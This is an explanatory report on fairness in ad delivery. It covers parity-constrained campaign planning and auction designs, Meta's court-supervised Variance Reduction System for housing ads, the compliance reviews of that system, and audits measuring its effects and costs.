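Suppose a city has 100,000 adults and the goal is 1,000 votes. Parity then means one vote for every 100 adults in each group. If the weights are the groups' sizes, the spending rate is the amount spent per adult.

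| Group | Share of adults | Cost per vote | Spending per adult needed for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $10 | 10¢ |
| B | 30% | $12 | 12¢ |
| C | 20% | $30 | 30¢ |
| D | 10% | $60 | 60¢ |

A single campaign for everyone would cost $13.64 per vote, but group D would cast only 2% of the votes. Four separate campaigns would reach exact parity at $19.60 per vote, so the same budget would produce about 30% fewer votes.

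With two campaigns, the city might spend 12¢ per adult on A and B and 60¢ per adult on C and D. Every group then produces at least one vote per 100 adults, but C produces two. The total is 1,280 votes instead of 1,000, and because of the extra votes from C, the other three groups each have a smaller share of the votes than of the population.

### Finding the best plan

Three facts make the best plan easier to find. A group that reaches its target belongs in the campaign with the lowest spending rate that meets the target, because a higher rate would only add surplus votes. Each campaign's spending rate should equal the minimum rate of one of its groups; otherwise the planner could lower it. If the groups are sorted by minimum rate, each campaign draws its groups from one unbroken stretch of the list, though it may skip some.

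The algorithm uses *dynamic programming*, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. Let V(j, i, m) be the smallest share of the planned votes with which j campaigns can bring at least m of the first i groups to their targets, if the last campaign's spending rate is the minimum for group i. Then

V(j, i, m) = min over ℓ and m′ of [ V(j − 1, ℓ, m − m′) + K(ℓ, i, m′) ]

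The first term covers the groups up to ℓ with one fewer campaign. The second, K(ℓ, i, m′), is the smallest share of votes the last campaign needs to satisfy m′ of the groups from ℓ + 1 to i. The answer is the largest m for which k campaigns need no more than 100% of the planned votes. The published formula has "max" instead of "min", which must be a misprint because V is a minimum. The published starting case also mistakenly skips the first group.

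The running time grows in proportion to kn⁵. For 12 groups and four campaigns, that is about a million steps, which takes a computer very little time.

The choice of objective is a bigger problem than speed. The algorithm spends nothing on groups it cannot bring up to the target, and it counts groups regardless of their size or the cost of a vote. In the invented city, two campaigns can bring at most three groups to parity. The plan with the fewest votes leaves out group A, which is 40% of the population, and gets 800 votes for $21,600, or $27 each. A plan that leaves out D instead gets 980 votes for $14,400, or $14.69 each. Both plans bring three groups to parity, so they score equally under the objective, but most cities would surely prefer the second.

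Gelauff and colleagues also give algorithms for two other objectives. The first objective gives partial credit to groups that fall short of parity, and the algorithm's solution scores at least half the best possible score. The second is to minimise variation distance. The algorithm's solution has at most twice the smallest possible distance, though it may need one extra campaign. This objective penalises leaving out a large group, but small groups can still be neglected.

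### The Greensboro simulation

The researchers tested the counting objective on Greensboro's 12 groups. They weighted each group by its number of voters and estimated votes per dollar from the two list campaigns, one aimed at African American voters and one at all other voters.

| Target, as a share of parity | Groups reaching it, two campaigns | Cost per vote, two campaigns | Groups reaching it, four campaigns | Cost per vote, four campaigns |
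|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | $23.73 | 12 | $22.47 |
| 70% | 10 | $32.07 | 12 | $25.09 |
| 90% | 9 | $39.30 | 11 | $30.62 |
| 100% | 9 | $43.67 | 11 | $34.02 |

With four campaigns, more groups reached each parity target than with two, and each vote cost less. Four campaigns can use four different spending rates, so they waste less money on groups that have already reached their targets. Raising the target from half of parity to full parity increased the cost per vote by about 51% with four campaigns, so a fixed budget would buy about a third fewer votes. With two campaigns, the cost rose by 84%. The researchers do not report the cost per vote without a parity target, so the simulation cannot show the full cost of parity.

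Unsurprisingly, one group missed full parity even with four campaigns, since exact parity for 12 groups generally takes 12 campaigns. If one group is left out, its share of the votes can offset the others' surpluses.

The reported costs may be too low at the stricter targets. With either number of campaigns, the cost at the 90% target is almost exactly nine-tenths of the cost at full parity, while the number of groups and the relative size of the smallest campaign are the same. This suggests that both rows describe the same plan, with every budget scaled down equally for the 90% target. Such scaling should not change the cost per vote, so each reported figure is probably a budget that buys somewhat less than one vote. For the invented city, the same calculation would divide $21,600 by the planned 1,000 votes and give $21.60 per vote, when the true cost is $27.

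The researchers also introduced a smaller error in the other direction by counting completed surveys instead of votes. Up to a quarter of voters in some groups may have skipped the survey. If so, a vote from those groups would cost up to a quarter less than the simulation implies.

The estimates for groups with few responses are much less certain. If a group had produced no surveys, the researchers credited it with one, because otherwise the algorithm would have no finite cost for reaching that group. By a standard statistical calculation, a single response is compatible with a true response rate anywhere from about a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times that rate. These groups also need the most money per adult, so errors in their estimates have a large effect on the plan.

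The simulation also assumes that a group responds equally well in a large campaign and a small one. With four campaigns, the smallest covered about 7% of the voter list, compared with 20% to 44% with two. The earlier test on Greensboro's African American list suggests that clicks would cost more in such a small campaign, so the real advantage of four campaigns may be smaller than the simulation shows.

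A city could correct some of these errors during the vote. Gelauff and colleagues suggest regularly recalculating response rates and updating the campaigns to match, but they warn that even a few days of spending based on poor estimates can noticeably skew the final shares.

### Building parity into the auction

A platform could change the auction for every advertiser, whereas an advertiser can change only its own campaigns. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019) describes how an auction can produce a skew that no advertiser intended. In its example, a job advertiser bids $1 for every user, a second advertiser bids $1 only for women, and the platform breaks ties at random. After 20 men and 20 women have visited, the job advertiser has spent its $30 budget and reached all 20 men but only about 10 of the women.

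Celis and colleagues design an auction in which the platform limits each group's share of an advertiser's impressions. They start from Myerson's auction, the standard design for maximising the seller's revenue, which ranks advertisers by their bids after a correction based on how each advertiser's bids usually vary. They prove that the most profitable way to meet the limits is to add a fixed amount, called a shift, to each advertiser's corrected bid for each group. The job advertiser would get a higher shift for women than for men. The advertiser with the highest total wins, and no advertiser can gain by misstating what an impression is worth to it.

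The shift is the same for everyone in a group, so an advertiser still tends to win the people in that group whom it values most. Separate thresholds for each group have the same effect in selection.

The researchers tested the auction on about 20 million bids that advertisers made for Yahoo's 1,000 most popular search keywords in 2002 and 2003. The data don't include users' gender or race, so the researchers used pairs of related keywords to represent two groups of users. Of 14,380 pairs, they used the 3,282 in which the ordinary auction was most unbalanced. They raised the minimum share that each advertiser had to receive from each keyword until it reached 50%. Even at that level, the platform lost less than 5% of its revenue, and less than 5% of wins moved from one advertiser to another. The results were similar with up to six keywords in place of two.

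The loss can be small because an auction turns slight differences in bids into large differences in delivery. Suppose one advertiser bids $1.02 for men and $0.98 for women, and another bids $1 for both. The first wins every man and no women. Giving each advertiser half of each group lowers the total of the accepted bids for one man and one woman from $2.02 to an average of $2.00, a loss of about 1%.

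*Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (Chawla and Jagadeesan, 2020) found the same exaggeration in Yahoo data, where users who attracted nearly identical bids often saw very different advertisements. The paper studies *individual fairness*, which requires similar treatment for similar people and does not compare groups. Its alternative auction kept over 90% of the total value of the winning bids under a wide range of settings, so it seems that much of the disparity in auctions like these can be removed with little loss of value.

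But the Yahoo test left out some of the most expensive cases, because Celis and colleagues removed advertisers who won less than 5% of the auctions for a keyword. A platform would have to help those advertisers most to balance their audiences. The test also measured the platform's revenue, not the advertisers' profits. An advertiser could reach as many people as before and still lose money if more of them were people it valued less.

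### Bidding for balance

An advertiser can also pursue balance by adjusting its own bids, without changing the auction. In *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions*, Nasr and Tschantz (2019) consider an advertiser that never lets the numbers of men and women who see its advertisement differ by more than K. They assume a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Without a parity rule, the best bid in such an auction is what the impression is worth to the advertiser.

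The rule changes this, because each win affects which auctions the advertiser can enter later. In their example, K is 1 and the advertiser values every impression at 20, while other advertisers bid 21 for women and 5 for men. Suppose a woman arrives, followed by two men. An advertiser that bids 20 loses the auction for the woman, wins the first man for a profit of 15, and then has to sit out the next auction. If it bids 22 for the woman, it pays 21 and loses 1, but it can then win both men, for a total profit of 29.

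It can also pay to bid less than an impression is worth. If the next two users will probably be men and the advertiser can win only one of them, it can bid low for the first in the hope of a bargain. The general rule is

best bid = value of the impression + discount × (expected future profit after winning − expected future profit after losing)

The discount reflects the chance that the campaign will end before the next auction. The expected profits depend only on the current gap between men and women and on the gender of the next user, so the advertiser can calculate all its bids in advance. When the gap reaches K, the advertiser stops bidding for the group that is ahead. Nasr and Tschantz derive a similar strategy for a looser rule, based on the American guideline that one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of another's.

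They simulated auctions with 10 bidders, using Yahoo bids for some tests and invented bids for others. In one set of invented bids, a typical competing bid was three times as high for a woman as for a man. The advertiser lost most when women were both expensive and rare, because competitors won the few women available and the advertiser then had to stop bidding for men as well. The strategy gave better results than bidding each impression's ordinary value while following the parity rule. The researchers describe the cost to advertisers as manageable in the more realistic settings but show it only in graphs.

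The platform's revenue fell by 0.7% in the worst case, and in most cases it did not fall at all, because advertisers under the rule often bid more for the scarcer group. In the Yahoo simulations, revenue rose as more advertisers adopted the looser rule. The additional money comes from advertisers bidding against one another for the same scarce impressions, so a rule that one employer can afford could cost each employer more if all of them followed it.

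### Taxes and subsidies

The platform could also balance each advertiser's impressions between the two groups by changing the prices that advertisers pay. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier, who all worked at Meta, show how to do this in *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (2022). They treat advertising as a *Fisher market*, in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for a limited supply and prices settle where supply equals demand. The platform taxes an advertiser's impressions in the group it reaches too often and subsidises those in the other group by the same amount.

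Suppose an advertiser values every impression at 20¢, and an impression costs 5¢ for a man and 21¢ for a woman. It will show its ad only to men. A tax of 8¢ on men's impressions and a subsidy of 8¢ on women's bring both prices to 13¢, so the advertiser is equally willing to buy either and can split its impressions evenly. The tax and subsidy then cancel out, and one impression of each kind still costs 26¢ in total.

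The platform can set the taxes without knowing what impressions are worth to advertisers. It can start with no tax, raise it while the advertiser's audience is unbalanced and lower it if the balance tips too far the other way. Peysakhovich and colleagues prove that this process reaches the right taxes if the adjustments shrink gradually at a suitable rate. In 50 simulated markets for each kind of rule, even adjustments that did not shrink in this way soon brought the average allocation close to the required balance.

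But they also show that a market can meet a parity rule without helping anybody. In their example, an advertiser values all the impressions in one group at 0.4 and all those in another at 1.5. Without the rule, it buys a third of the second group's impressions and none of the first's. With the rule, it must buy equal amounts from both. All the impressions in both groups together are worth 1.9 to the advertiser but cost 2, so it leaves the market. The second group loses its advertisements and the first group still gets none. If another advertiser had been reaching the first group and left for the same reason, that group would be worse off too.

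To see how often the parity rule reduces the disadvantaged group's exposure, they generated 100 random markets with eight advertisers and ten items to buy. In each, the disadvantaged group initially got at most 70% of the other group's exposure. The rule never reduced it further. However, the simulation made a reduction unlikely, because it drew every advertiser's values from the same range and nearly all advertisers spent their whole budgets. Housing or job advertisers who could get better returns elsewhere would be more likely to leave.

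### When parity becomes levelling down

Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, warn that attempts to make advertising fairer may backfire if their designers overlook side effects. One example is levelling down, which closes a gap by giving the better-served group less. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases where fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

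The invented advertiser from the tax example shows when a parity rule has this effect. Suppose it has $26 to spend, still values every impression at 20¢, and can buy as many impressions to men as it likes at 5¢ each. Without a rule, it buys 520 impressions, all to men. The table shows what it buys if a rule requires equal numbers of impressions to men and women.

| Price of a woman's impression | Price of a pair | Men reached under the rule | Women reached under the rule | Total change |
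|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¢ | 15¢ | 173 | 173 | −33% |
| 21¢ | 26¢ | 100 | 100 | −62% |
| 36¢ | 41¢ | 0 | 0 | −100% |

In the first two rows, women gain impressions and men lose many more. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much an additional impression is worth to each group. In the third row, a pair costs more than the 40¢ it is worth, so the advertiser stops buying and the rule only levels down, reducing men's impressions without increasing women's. A tax and subsidy would not prevent this, because they would bring both prices to 20.5¢, which is still more than the advertiser would pay.

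Pure levelling down therefore occurs when the average price of a balanced audience exceeds its average value to the advertiser. It is most likely when one group costs much more to reach than the other, when the advertiser makes little profit on each impression, or when it can easily spend its money elsewhere. A shortage of people in one group has a similar effect. If the advertiser in Nasr and Tschantz's model can win only 10 women and K is 5, it can reach at most 15 men.

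A minimum level of exposure can avoid some of this harm. The platform sets a floor on the impressions the disadvantaged group receives from certain advertisers, and subsidises those impressions until the advertisers buy enough, without limiting how many the other group gets. Peysakhovich and colleagues simulated markets in which the chosen advertisers initially won less than 15% of the disadvantaged group's impressions, and set the floor at 30%. Most of these advertisers gained, largely at the expense of other advertisers, though a few lost because the subsidy increased competition for impressions they had been buying. A floor guarantees that the group gets more than it had before, though not that it reaches parity.

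Levelling down can also affect people who never wanted equal exposure. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2019) gives the example of two people who are equally qualified for a credit card, one of whom is also looking for daycare. Daycare advertisements take up some of the parent's slots, so the parent sees fewer credit offers. Equalising credit advertisements would mean showing the parent fewer daycare advertisements or withholding credit offers from the other person, and neither of them would want that. The example is less convincing when the user does not want the competing advertisements, as when cosmetics companies outbid employers for women who are looking for work.

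### From simulated auctions to live ones

Real advertisers can react to a parity rule in ways these simulations leave out. The Yahoo tests used bids that advertisers made when no such rule existed, and Nasr and Tschantz assume that competitors without a parity constraint always bid what an impression is worth to them. A real advertiser might cut its budget, move to another platform or redesign its advertisement. *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?* addresses part of this problem with a theoretical model in which advertisers adjust their spending to the platform's fairness policy. These reactions could make the platform's actual loss larger or smaller than the 5% and 0.7% found in the simulations.

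Live auctions are also harder to balance because campaigns start and finish at different times, which Celis and colleagues acknowledge their model ignores. A shift that balances a job advertisement one week may be too small the next, when a large retailer starts bidding for women. The platform would have to keep estimating the shifts from recent bids, and a short campaign might end before the estimates caught up.

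The simulated auctions also simplify how platforms choose a winner. Nasr and Tschantz treat a bid as an offer to pay for showing the advertisement, whereas Meta also considers how likely each user is to act. If Meta predicts that men are more likely to act, an employer may have to raise its bid for women much further than it would need to just to beat the competing bids. An advertiser also has to know the next user's gender before it bids, which requires data that the platform may not share.

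The auction methods mainly balance impressions, and this may not balance outcomes. *Online Advertisement Allocation Under Customer Choices and Algorithmic Fairness* measures fairness one stage later, in clicks, but people who click do not always apply for the job or vote.

In principle, a platform could aim for outcome parity by showing more impressions to less responsive groups. The auction designed by Celis and colleagues could enforce unequal shares as easily as equal ones, but the platform would first need to know each group's response rate. For a city vote, only the city can measure that rate.

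## Legal and compliance records: parity rules for job and housing ads

In January 2023, Meta began applying a parity rule in live auctions for all housing ads on its platforms in the United States, to settle a federal lawsuit. Several audits had already found that its system skewed the delivery of job and housing ads that advertisers had not aimed at a particular group.

### Audits of neutral targeting

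An auditor who sees a job ad reaching mostly men has to rule out the advertiser's choices as the cause. The usual method, which Imana and colleagues credit to Ali and colleagues, is to run paired ads with the same targeting, so that differences in delivery come from the platform. In the 2019 tests by Ali and colleagues, Facebook showed ads for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male and 72% White. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers reached an audience that was 75% Black.

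In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested whether qualifications explain gender skew in ad delivery, as a platform might argue if it showed lumber jobs to fewer women. They paired ads for jobs that require the same qualifications but have different workforces. For example, Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and Instacart's are mostly women. Facebook's delivery followed the existing gender mix, so qualifications could not explain the skew. The test found no such skew on LinkedIn. In 2024, they used a similar design for colleges and found that Meta showed ads for for-profit colleges to relatively more Black users than ads for public ones.

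The campaign group Global Witness ran a simpler test in the United Kingdom in 2021. It advertised four jobs and let Facebook choose the audience. The audience for the mechanic ad was 96% men, and the audience for the nursery nurse ad was 95% women. This test can't separate the effect of Facebook's predictions from other causes, such as the prices other advertisers were paying.

Those prices alone can skew delivery. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an ad for science and technology careers in 191 countries that was meant to be gender-neutral. Over 20% more men than women saw it, but women who saw it were more likely than men to click, so predicted interest is a poor explanation. Women, especially younger ones, cost more to reach because other advertisers compete for their attention, so a system that optimizes for cheap impressions will show the ad to more men.

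Removing gender from the platform's predictions would not correct a skew caused by prices. A rule about the final mix of impressions covers skews from both predictions and prices, and Meta (2023) describes its correction as reducing the gap between groups "no matter the cause."

### The lawsuit and the settlement

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development opened a case against Meta, then called Facebook, in 2018 and charged it with housing discrimination in March 2019. The Justice Department sued the company in June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day.

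The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, explained in *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc* that the complaint challenged three parts of Meta's advertising system. Meta had let advertisers choose or exclude audiences using traits that the Fair Housing Act protects. Its lookalike tool had used some of those traits to find similar users. Its delivery algorithm also used them to select who in the chosen audience would see an ad. HUD found that this algorithm could exclude users even when an advertiser wanted a diverse audience.

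The government's complaint used two legal theories. *Disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination, and the government argued that Meta deliberately classified users by protected traits and designed algorithms that relied on those traits. *Disparate impact* occurs when a practice burdens a protected group more heavily without sufficient justification, whether or not the discrimination is intentional.

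No court ruled on either theory. Meta denied wrongdoing and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022), also disputed whether the Fair Housing Act applied to the conduct. The case therefore set no precedent requiring other platforms to balance their audiences.

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, and stopped offering Special Ad Audiences for housing. It also had to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The two sides had until the end of 2022 to agree on how far VRS must reduce demographic gaps in ad delivery, or the settlement would lapse and the government could return to court. They agreed in January 2023, after a short extension, which kept Meta under court oversight until June 27, 2026.

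### What the rule measures

The settlement compares the mix of people who received the advertisement's impressions with a baseline mix of impressions from the eligible audience. The eligible audience here includes only users who saw any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days.

The baseline is based on impressions rather than people: it weights each eligible user by the number of advertisements they saw in those 30 days. If an eligible audience has 1,000 men who saw an average of 400 advertisements each and 1,000 women who saw an average of 600, the baseline is 40% men and 60% women.

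In the settlement, *variance* means the gap between the two mixes. It is the variation distance used earlier, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share in one mix and its share in the other.

If men receive 52% of a housing ad's impressions in this example, the variance is ½ × (12% + 12%), or 12%. Meta would have to move 12% of the impressions from men to women to match the baseline. The same delivery would be only two percentage points from parity if the baseline were the number of people in the audience.

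The weighting is convenient for a platform because people who spend more time on it offer more chances to show them ads. But under the rule, a group whose members use the platform less should see fewer housing ads per person.

For race, the formula uses four groups. The figures below are invented.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of baseline | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
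| Share of impressions | 66% | 8% | 17% | 9% |
| Gap | 6 points | 7 points | 2 points | 1 point |

The gaps add up to 16 points, so the variance is 8%. This ad would pass a 10% threshold even though Black users received barely half their share of the impressions.

The rule also applies only to impressions, not to clicks, mortgage applications or flat rentals. It does not compare the audience with a city's population. If an advertiser chooses an area where few Black people live, or where few of them use Meta's platforms, the baseline will include few Black users, and VRS is designed to reproduce that mix.

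Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta describe the standard in two ways in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It resembles equal opportunity if fitting the advertiser's targeting counts as being qualified to see the ad, but it is closer to demographic parity if targeting is only a rough guide to who might be interested. The second reading seems better for housing, because living within 15 miles of a flat is weak evidence that somebody wants to rent it.

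### How VRS changes an auction

Once enough people have seen an advertisement, VRS counts its impressions by gender and estimated race and compares them with the baseline. Users report their own gender. Meta estimates race with BISG, which combines surnames with the racial make-up of an area, and assigns people to a group when the estimated probability passes 50%. BISG's errors, described earlier, therefore affect both the correction and the measure of its success.

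Meta adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out an individual's race from the totals, a technique called *differential privacy*. Every batch of impressions gets noise, and the error relative to the total falls slowly, halving only when the number of batches quadruples. VRS therefore measures the audiences of small campaigns less reliably, and it also has fewer chances to correct them.

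VRS then has to choose which users to favour without receiving anyone's gender or race. It receives a list of numbers summarising each user, which another model derives from how people respond to advertisements. Its input also shows which groups the advertisement has under-served so far, but not by how much.

Meta trained the system on simulated auctions. After each batch of impressions, the training program added a point for every impression to an under-served group and deducted one for every impression to an over-served group. Suppose women are under-served, and a batch of 10 impressions includes seven to women and three to men. The score is 7 − 3 = 4. The model receives only this total, with noise added, and has to estimate how much each of the 10 users contributed. Over many batches, it learns which kinds of users tend to appear in high-scoring batches.

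In effect, the model learns patterns of behaviour that serve as proxies for gender and race. Meta designed the noise partly to keep the model from learning any individual's traits accurately, which protects privacy but must also make the correction less precise.

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) uses one controller for gender and another for race, and it raises a bid only if both controllers output an increase. If an advertisement has reached too few women and too few Black users, the bid goes up for a user who is likely a Black woman. Showing the ad to a likely White woman would improve the gender mix but worsen the racial mix, so her bid does not go up.

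The vote affects one part of the auction formula:

total bid = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality score

Suppose an advertisement has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 2, and the strongest competitor's total is 14. With a multiplier of 1, the advertisement's total is 12 and it loses. With a multiplier of 1.3, its total is 15 and it wins.

The engineers chose a multiplier for raising bids that would have put a housing advertisement at the top of about 40% of past auctions. They also tested a version that, whenever the controllers do not vote to raise the bid, lowers it enough to put the advertisement at the bottom about 85% of the time. The auction designed by Celis and colleagues calculates a separate shift for each advertiser and group, whereas VRS uses the same few multipliers for all housing advertisements. VRS is therefore simpler to run, but it is not guaranteed to reach balance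 with the smallest loss of overall effectiveness.

The table shows how far each version reduced the share of housing advertisements with a variance above 10%.

| Test | Reduction for gender | Reduction for race |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, raising bids only | 84% | 51% |
| Simulation, raising and lowering bids | 92% | 68% |
| Live test, raising bids only | 54% | 30% |
| Live test, raising and lowering bids | 76% | 54% |

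Both versions did worse in the two-week live test than in simulation. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to the infrastructure needed for live delivery and to a simulator that imitates real auctions imperfectly. This difference is a reason for caution about the small losses found in the last section's simulated auctions. Race was harder to correct than gender in every test, probably because it has more categories and because Meta has to estimate users' race.

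The live test compared audiences, and the published results don't cover advertisers' costs or the number of people reached. Independent tests have since found that VRS raises the cost of reaching each person.

### Targets and compliance

The settlement sets *coverage* targets, which are the percentages of housing advertisements whose variance from the baseline must be no more than 10% or 5%. Not every advertisement has to meet these limits. A court letter from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) lists targets that rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed the same.

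Meta had to report its coverage every four months, and the consulting firm Guidehouse checked the reports. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. The table gives the results from two reviews for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

| Advertisements within the threshold | Target, April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, January to April 2024 | Result, May to August 2024 |
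|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, as well as slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. Even so, about one in seven of the larger ads in the second period had a racial gap of more than 10%, which the settlement allows.

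Neither Meta nor the Justice Department has said in these documents how many advertisements would pass without VRS, but a rough estimate is possible. In the second period, 6.3% of advertisements with at least 300 impressions exceeded the 10% threshold for gender and 16.2% exceeded it for race. If VRS was as effective then as in the better live test, about 27% would have exceeded the threshold for gender and 35% for race without the system, so roughly two-thirds of housing advertisements would have met the race threshold anyway. The estimate is uncertain because Meta may have changed VRS after the test.

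### What the reviewer could check

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (October 2024) describes a two-part check. Guidehouse first created 10 million invented users, each with a surname and postal area, and ran them through Meta's process for sampling audiences, estimating race and counting impressions. Meta's counts for each racial group differed from Guidehouse's by no more than about 0.02%. Guidehouse then recalculated variance and coverage from the impression totals that Meta supplied for each real advertisement, and its results matched Meta's exactly.

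The match confirms Meta's arithmetic, but not the totals Meta used. Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer had no privileged access to Meta's internal data, ran no test advertisements and received no information about costs. Comparing the two racial counts for invented users shows that Meta applied BISG correctly, but not whether BISG assigned real users the right race.

Guidehouse looked for weaknesses in the measure, including sampling error, since Meta estimates the baseline from about 6,000 eligible users for each advertisement. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points for a group that makes up half the audience, and unequal weights would make it somewhat larger. Guidehouse regarded 385 users as the minimum, which gives a margin of 5 points. That minimum is loose because one of the thresholds is itself 5%, but very few advertisements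 had samples that small.

Missing data also weakened the measurements. Meta left impressions out of the gender measure when it did not know the user's gender, and out of the race measure when it could not place the user in a large enough postal area. In the second period, the gender and race impression totals differed by more than 20% for 1.67% of advertisements. Guidehouse recalculated coverage as if all advertisements with large discrepancies had failed. For advertisements with at least 300 impressions, race coverage at the 10% threshold fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the 80.1% target.

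The choice of cutoff for BISG mattered more. On the invented data, raising it from 50% to 60% increased coverage for race at the 10% threshold by 2.3 points for the larger advertisements, more than the 1.9 points by which Meta had beaten the equivalent target in the first period. The cutoff Meta used made the target harder to meet, so there is no sign that Meta chose it to pass. But because changing the cutoff can move coverage this much, the compliance figures are not precise to the nearest point.

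Privacy noise also usually made Meta's results look worse, since random errors tend to make two similar mixes look less alike. Guidehouse identified an exception for ads with very few impressions in some racial groups, where Meta's practice of replacing negative counts with zero can make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

In its June 2024 review, Guidehouse also found that Meta had left out some advertisements that belonged to more than one restricted category, such as housing and credit. VRS had still processed these advertisements, and Meta met its targets when Guidehouse included them.

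If Meta had missed its targets in one period, it would only have had to explain the cause and describe how it would improve. The formal dispute process began only after misses in two consecutive periods, and a judge could then have ordered a remedy.

### VRS after the settlement

It is unclear whether VRS still operates. The settlement bound Meta only until June 27, 2026, and no known public record shows whether Meta kept using the system after that date. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page on *United States v. Meta Platforms* was updated in January 2025, before the settlement ended. It lists five Guidehouse reports, the last revised in December 2024.

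Job advertisements never had the same legal protection as housing advertisements. The court's coverage targets applied only to housing, and Guidehouse did not have to verify the results for jobs. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) announced that Meta had extended VRS to job and credit advertisements in the United States in October 2023 and would soon introduce it for housing and job advertisements in Canada. Meta made this extension voluntarily.

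Meta's separate limits on targeting seem to have outlasted the settlement. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published terms, recorded a live version of Meta's page on these categories in September 2026. But those limits restrict what advertisers can choose, and would not stop the delivery algorithm from favouring one group within a neutral audience, which was the problem VRS was built to correct.

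### Disparate impact in American law

Without a settlement, someone who objects to skewed delivery has to prove discrimination. American law does not require demographic parity. In 2015, the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but that a statistical gap alone is not enough to prove a violation. A plaintiff has to identify the policy that causes the gap, and the defendant can then argue that the policy serves a valid interest.

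Under this test, the cause of a skew in advertising matters again. A platform might find it easier to defend a gap caused by other advertisers' bids than one caused by its own predictions about who will click. VRS treats the two alike. The existence of VRS could also help a plaintiff, since it suggests that a platform can reduce such gaps. The platform could reply that the additional cost is too high.

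The federal government has become less willing to bring such cases. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to review existing court settlements that relied on them. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations for programmes that receive federal money. Neither step changed the Fair Housing Act, which only Congress can amend, or concerned disparate treatment, the other legal theory in the case against Meta.

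Private groups can still sue. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta in a District of Columbia court, alleging that it steered advertisements for for-profit colleges towards Black users. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann had reported this pattern the year before. Meta had not extended VRS to education advertisements.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European law has a similar concept, *indirect discrimination*, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Two national equality bodies have applied it to Facebook's job ads, after complaints supported by Global Witness's tests.

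The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, also concluded that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated indirectly by sex. Unlike the American settlement, both cases produced a finding against Meta. But neither decision is legally binding, so Meta did not have to adopt a correction like VRS or submit to regular checks. Meta said it disagreed with the French decision and was considering its options.

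## Paired-ad experiments: what Meta's correction cost

Guidehouse verified that VRS met its targets but received no information about what advertisers paid. Imana and colleagues measured the cost by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms as ordinary customers.

### The same advertisement with and without VRS

Meta applies VRS to any ad that the advertiser declares to be about housing, so the researchers ran each ad twice, once declared as housing and once with no declaration. None of the ads was actually about housing, because Meta can reject an undeclared housing ad and block the advertiser's future ones. Meta doesn't seem to reject other ads that carry the housing label, and the false label doesn't harm users, since it only makes the delivery rules stricter.

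They chose six advertisements that Meta's system might skew. They expected the system to show one, for a hair product, mostly to Black women and another, for golf, mostly to White men. The others were for two universities, an insurance product and a financial product. Each copy had a $20 budget and ran for 24 hours with the goal of getting clicks. The copies averaged about 1,500 impressions each, and VRS began to take effect after a few hours.

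The researchers uploaded lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters as audiences, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They targeted the two copies of an advertisement at different lists so that the copies would not compete for the same people. They repeated each comparison on three sets of voters and measured race and gender in separate tests, which made 36 pairs.

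Meta tells advertisers roughly where their viewers live, but not their race. In the race tests, the researchers took Black voters from some of the state's media markets and White voters from the others, so that a viewer's location revealed their race. An advertisement that happened to do well in one city could therefore look racially skewed. Earlier audits repeated every test with the markets swapped to control for this. Imana and colleagues skipped that step to avoid doubling their costs, noting that swapping had made little difference before. Skipping it also matters less here than in an ordinary audit, because any effect of location should apply to both copies of an advertisement.

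### How much VRS corrected

In the race tests, variance by the settlement's measure was above 10% for all 18 advertisements without VRS. With VRS, it was below 10% for all 18 and below 5% for 15 of them. In the gender tests, variance was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 advertisements without VRS, and VRS reduced variance further in only some cases.

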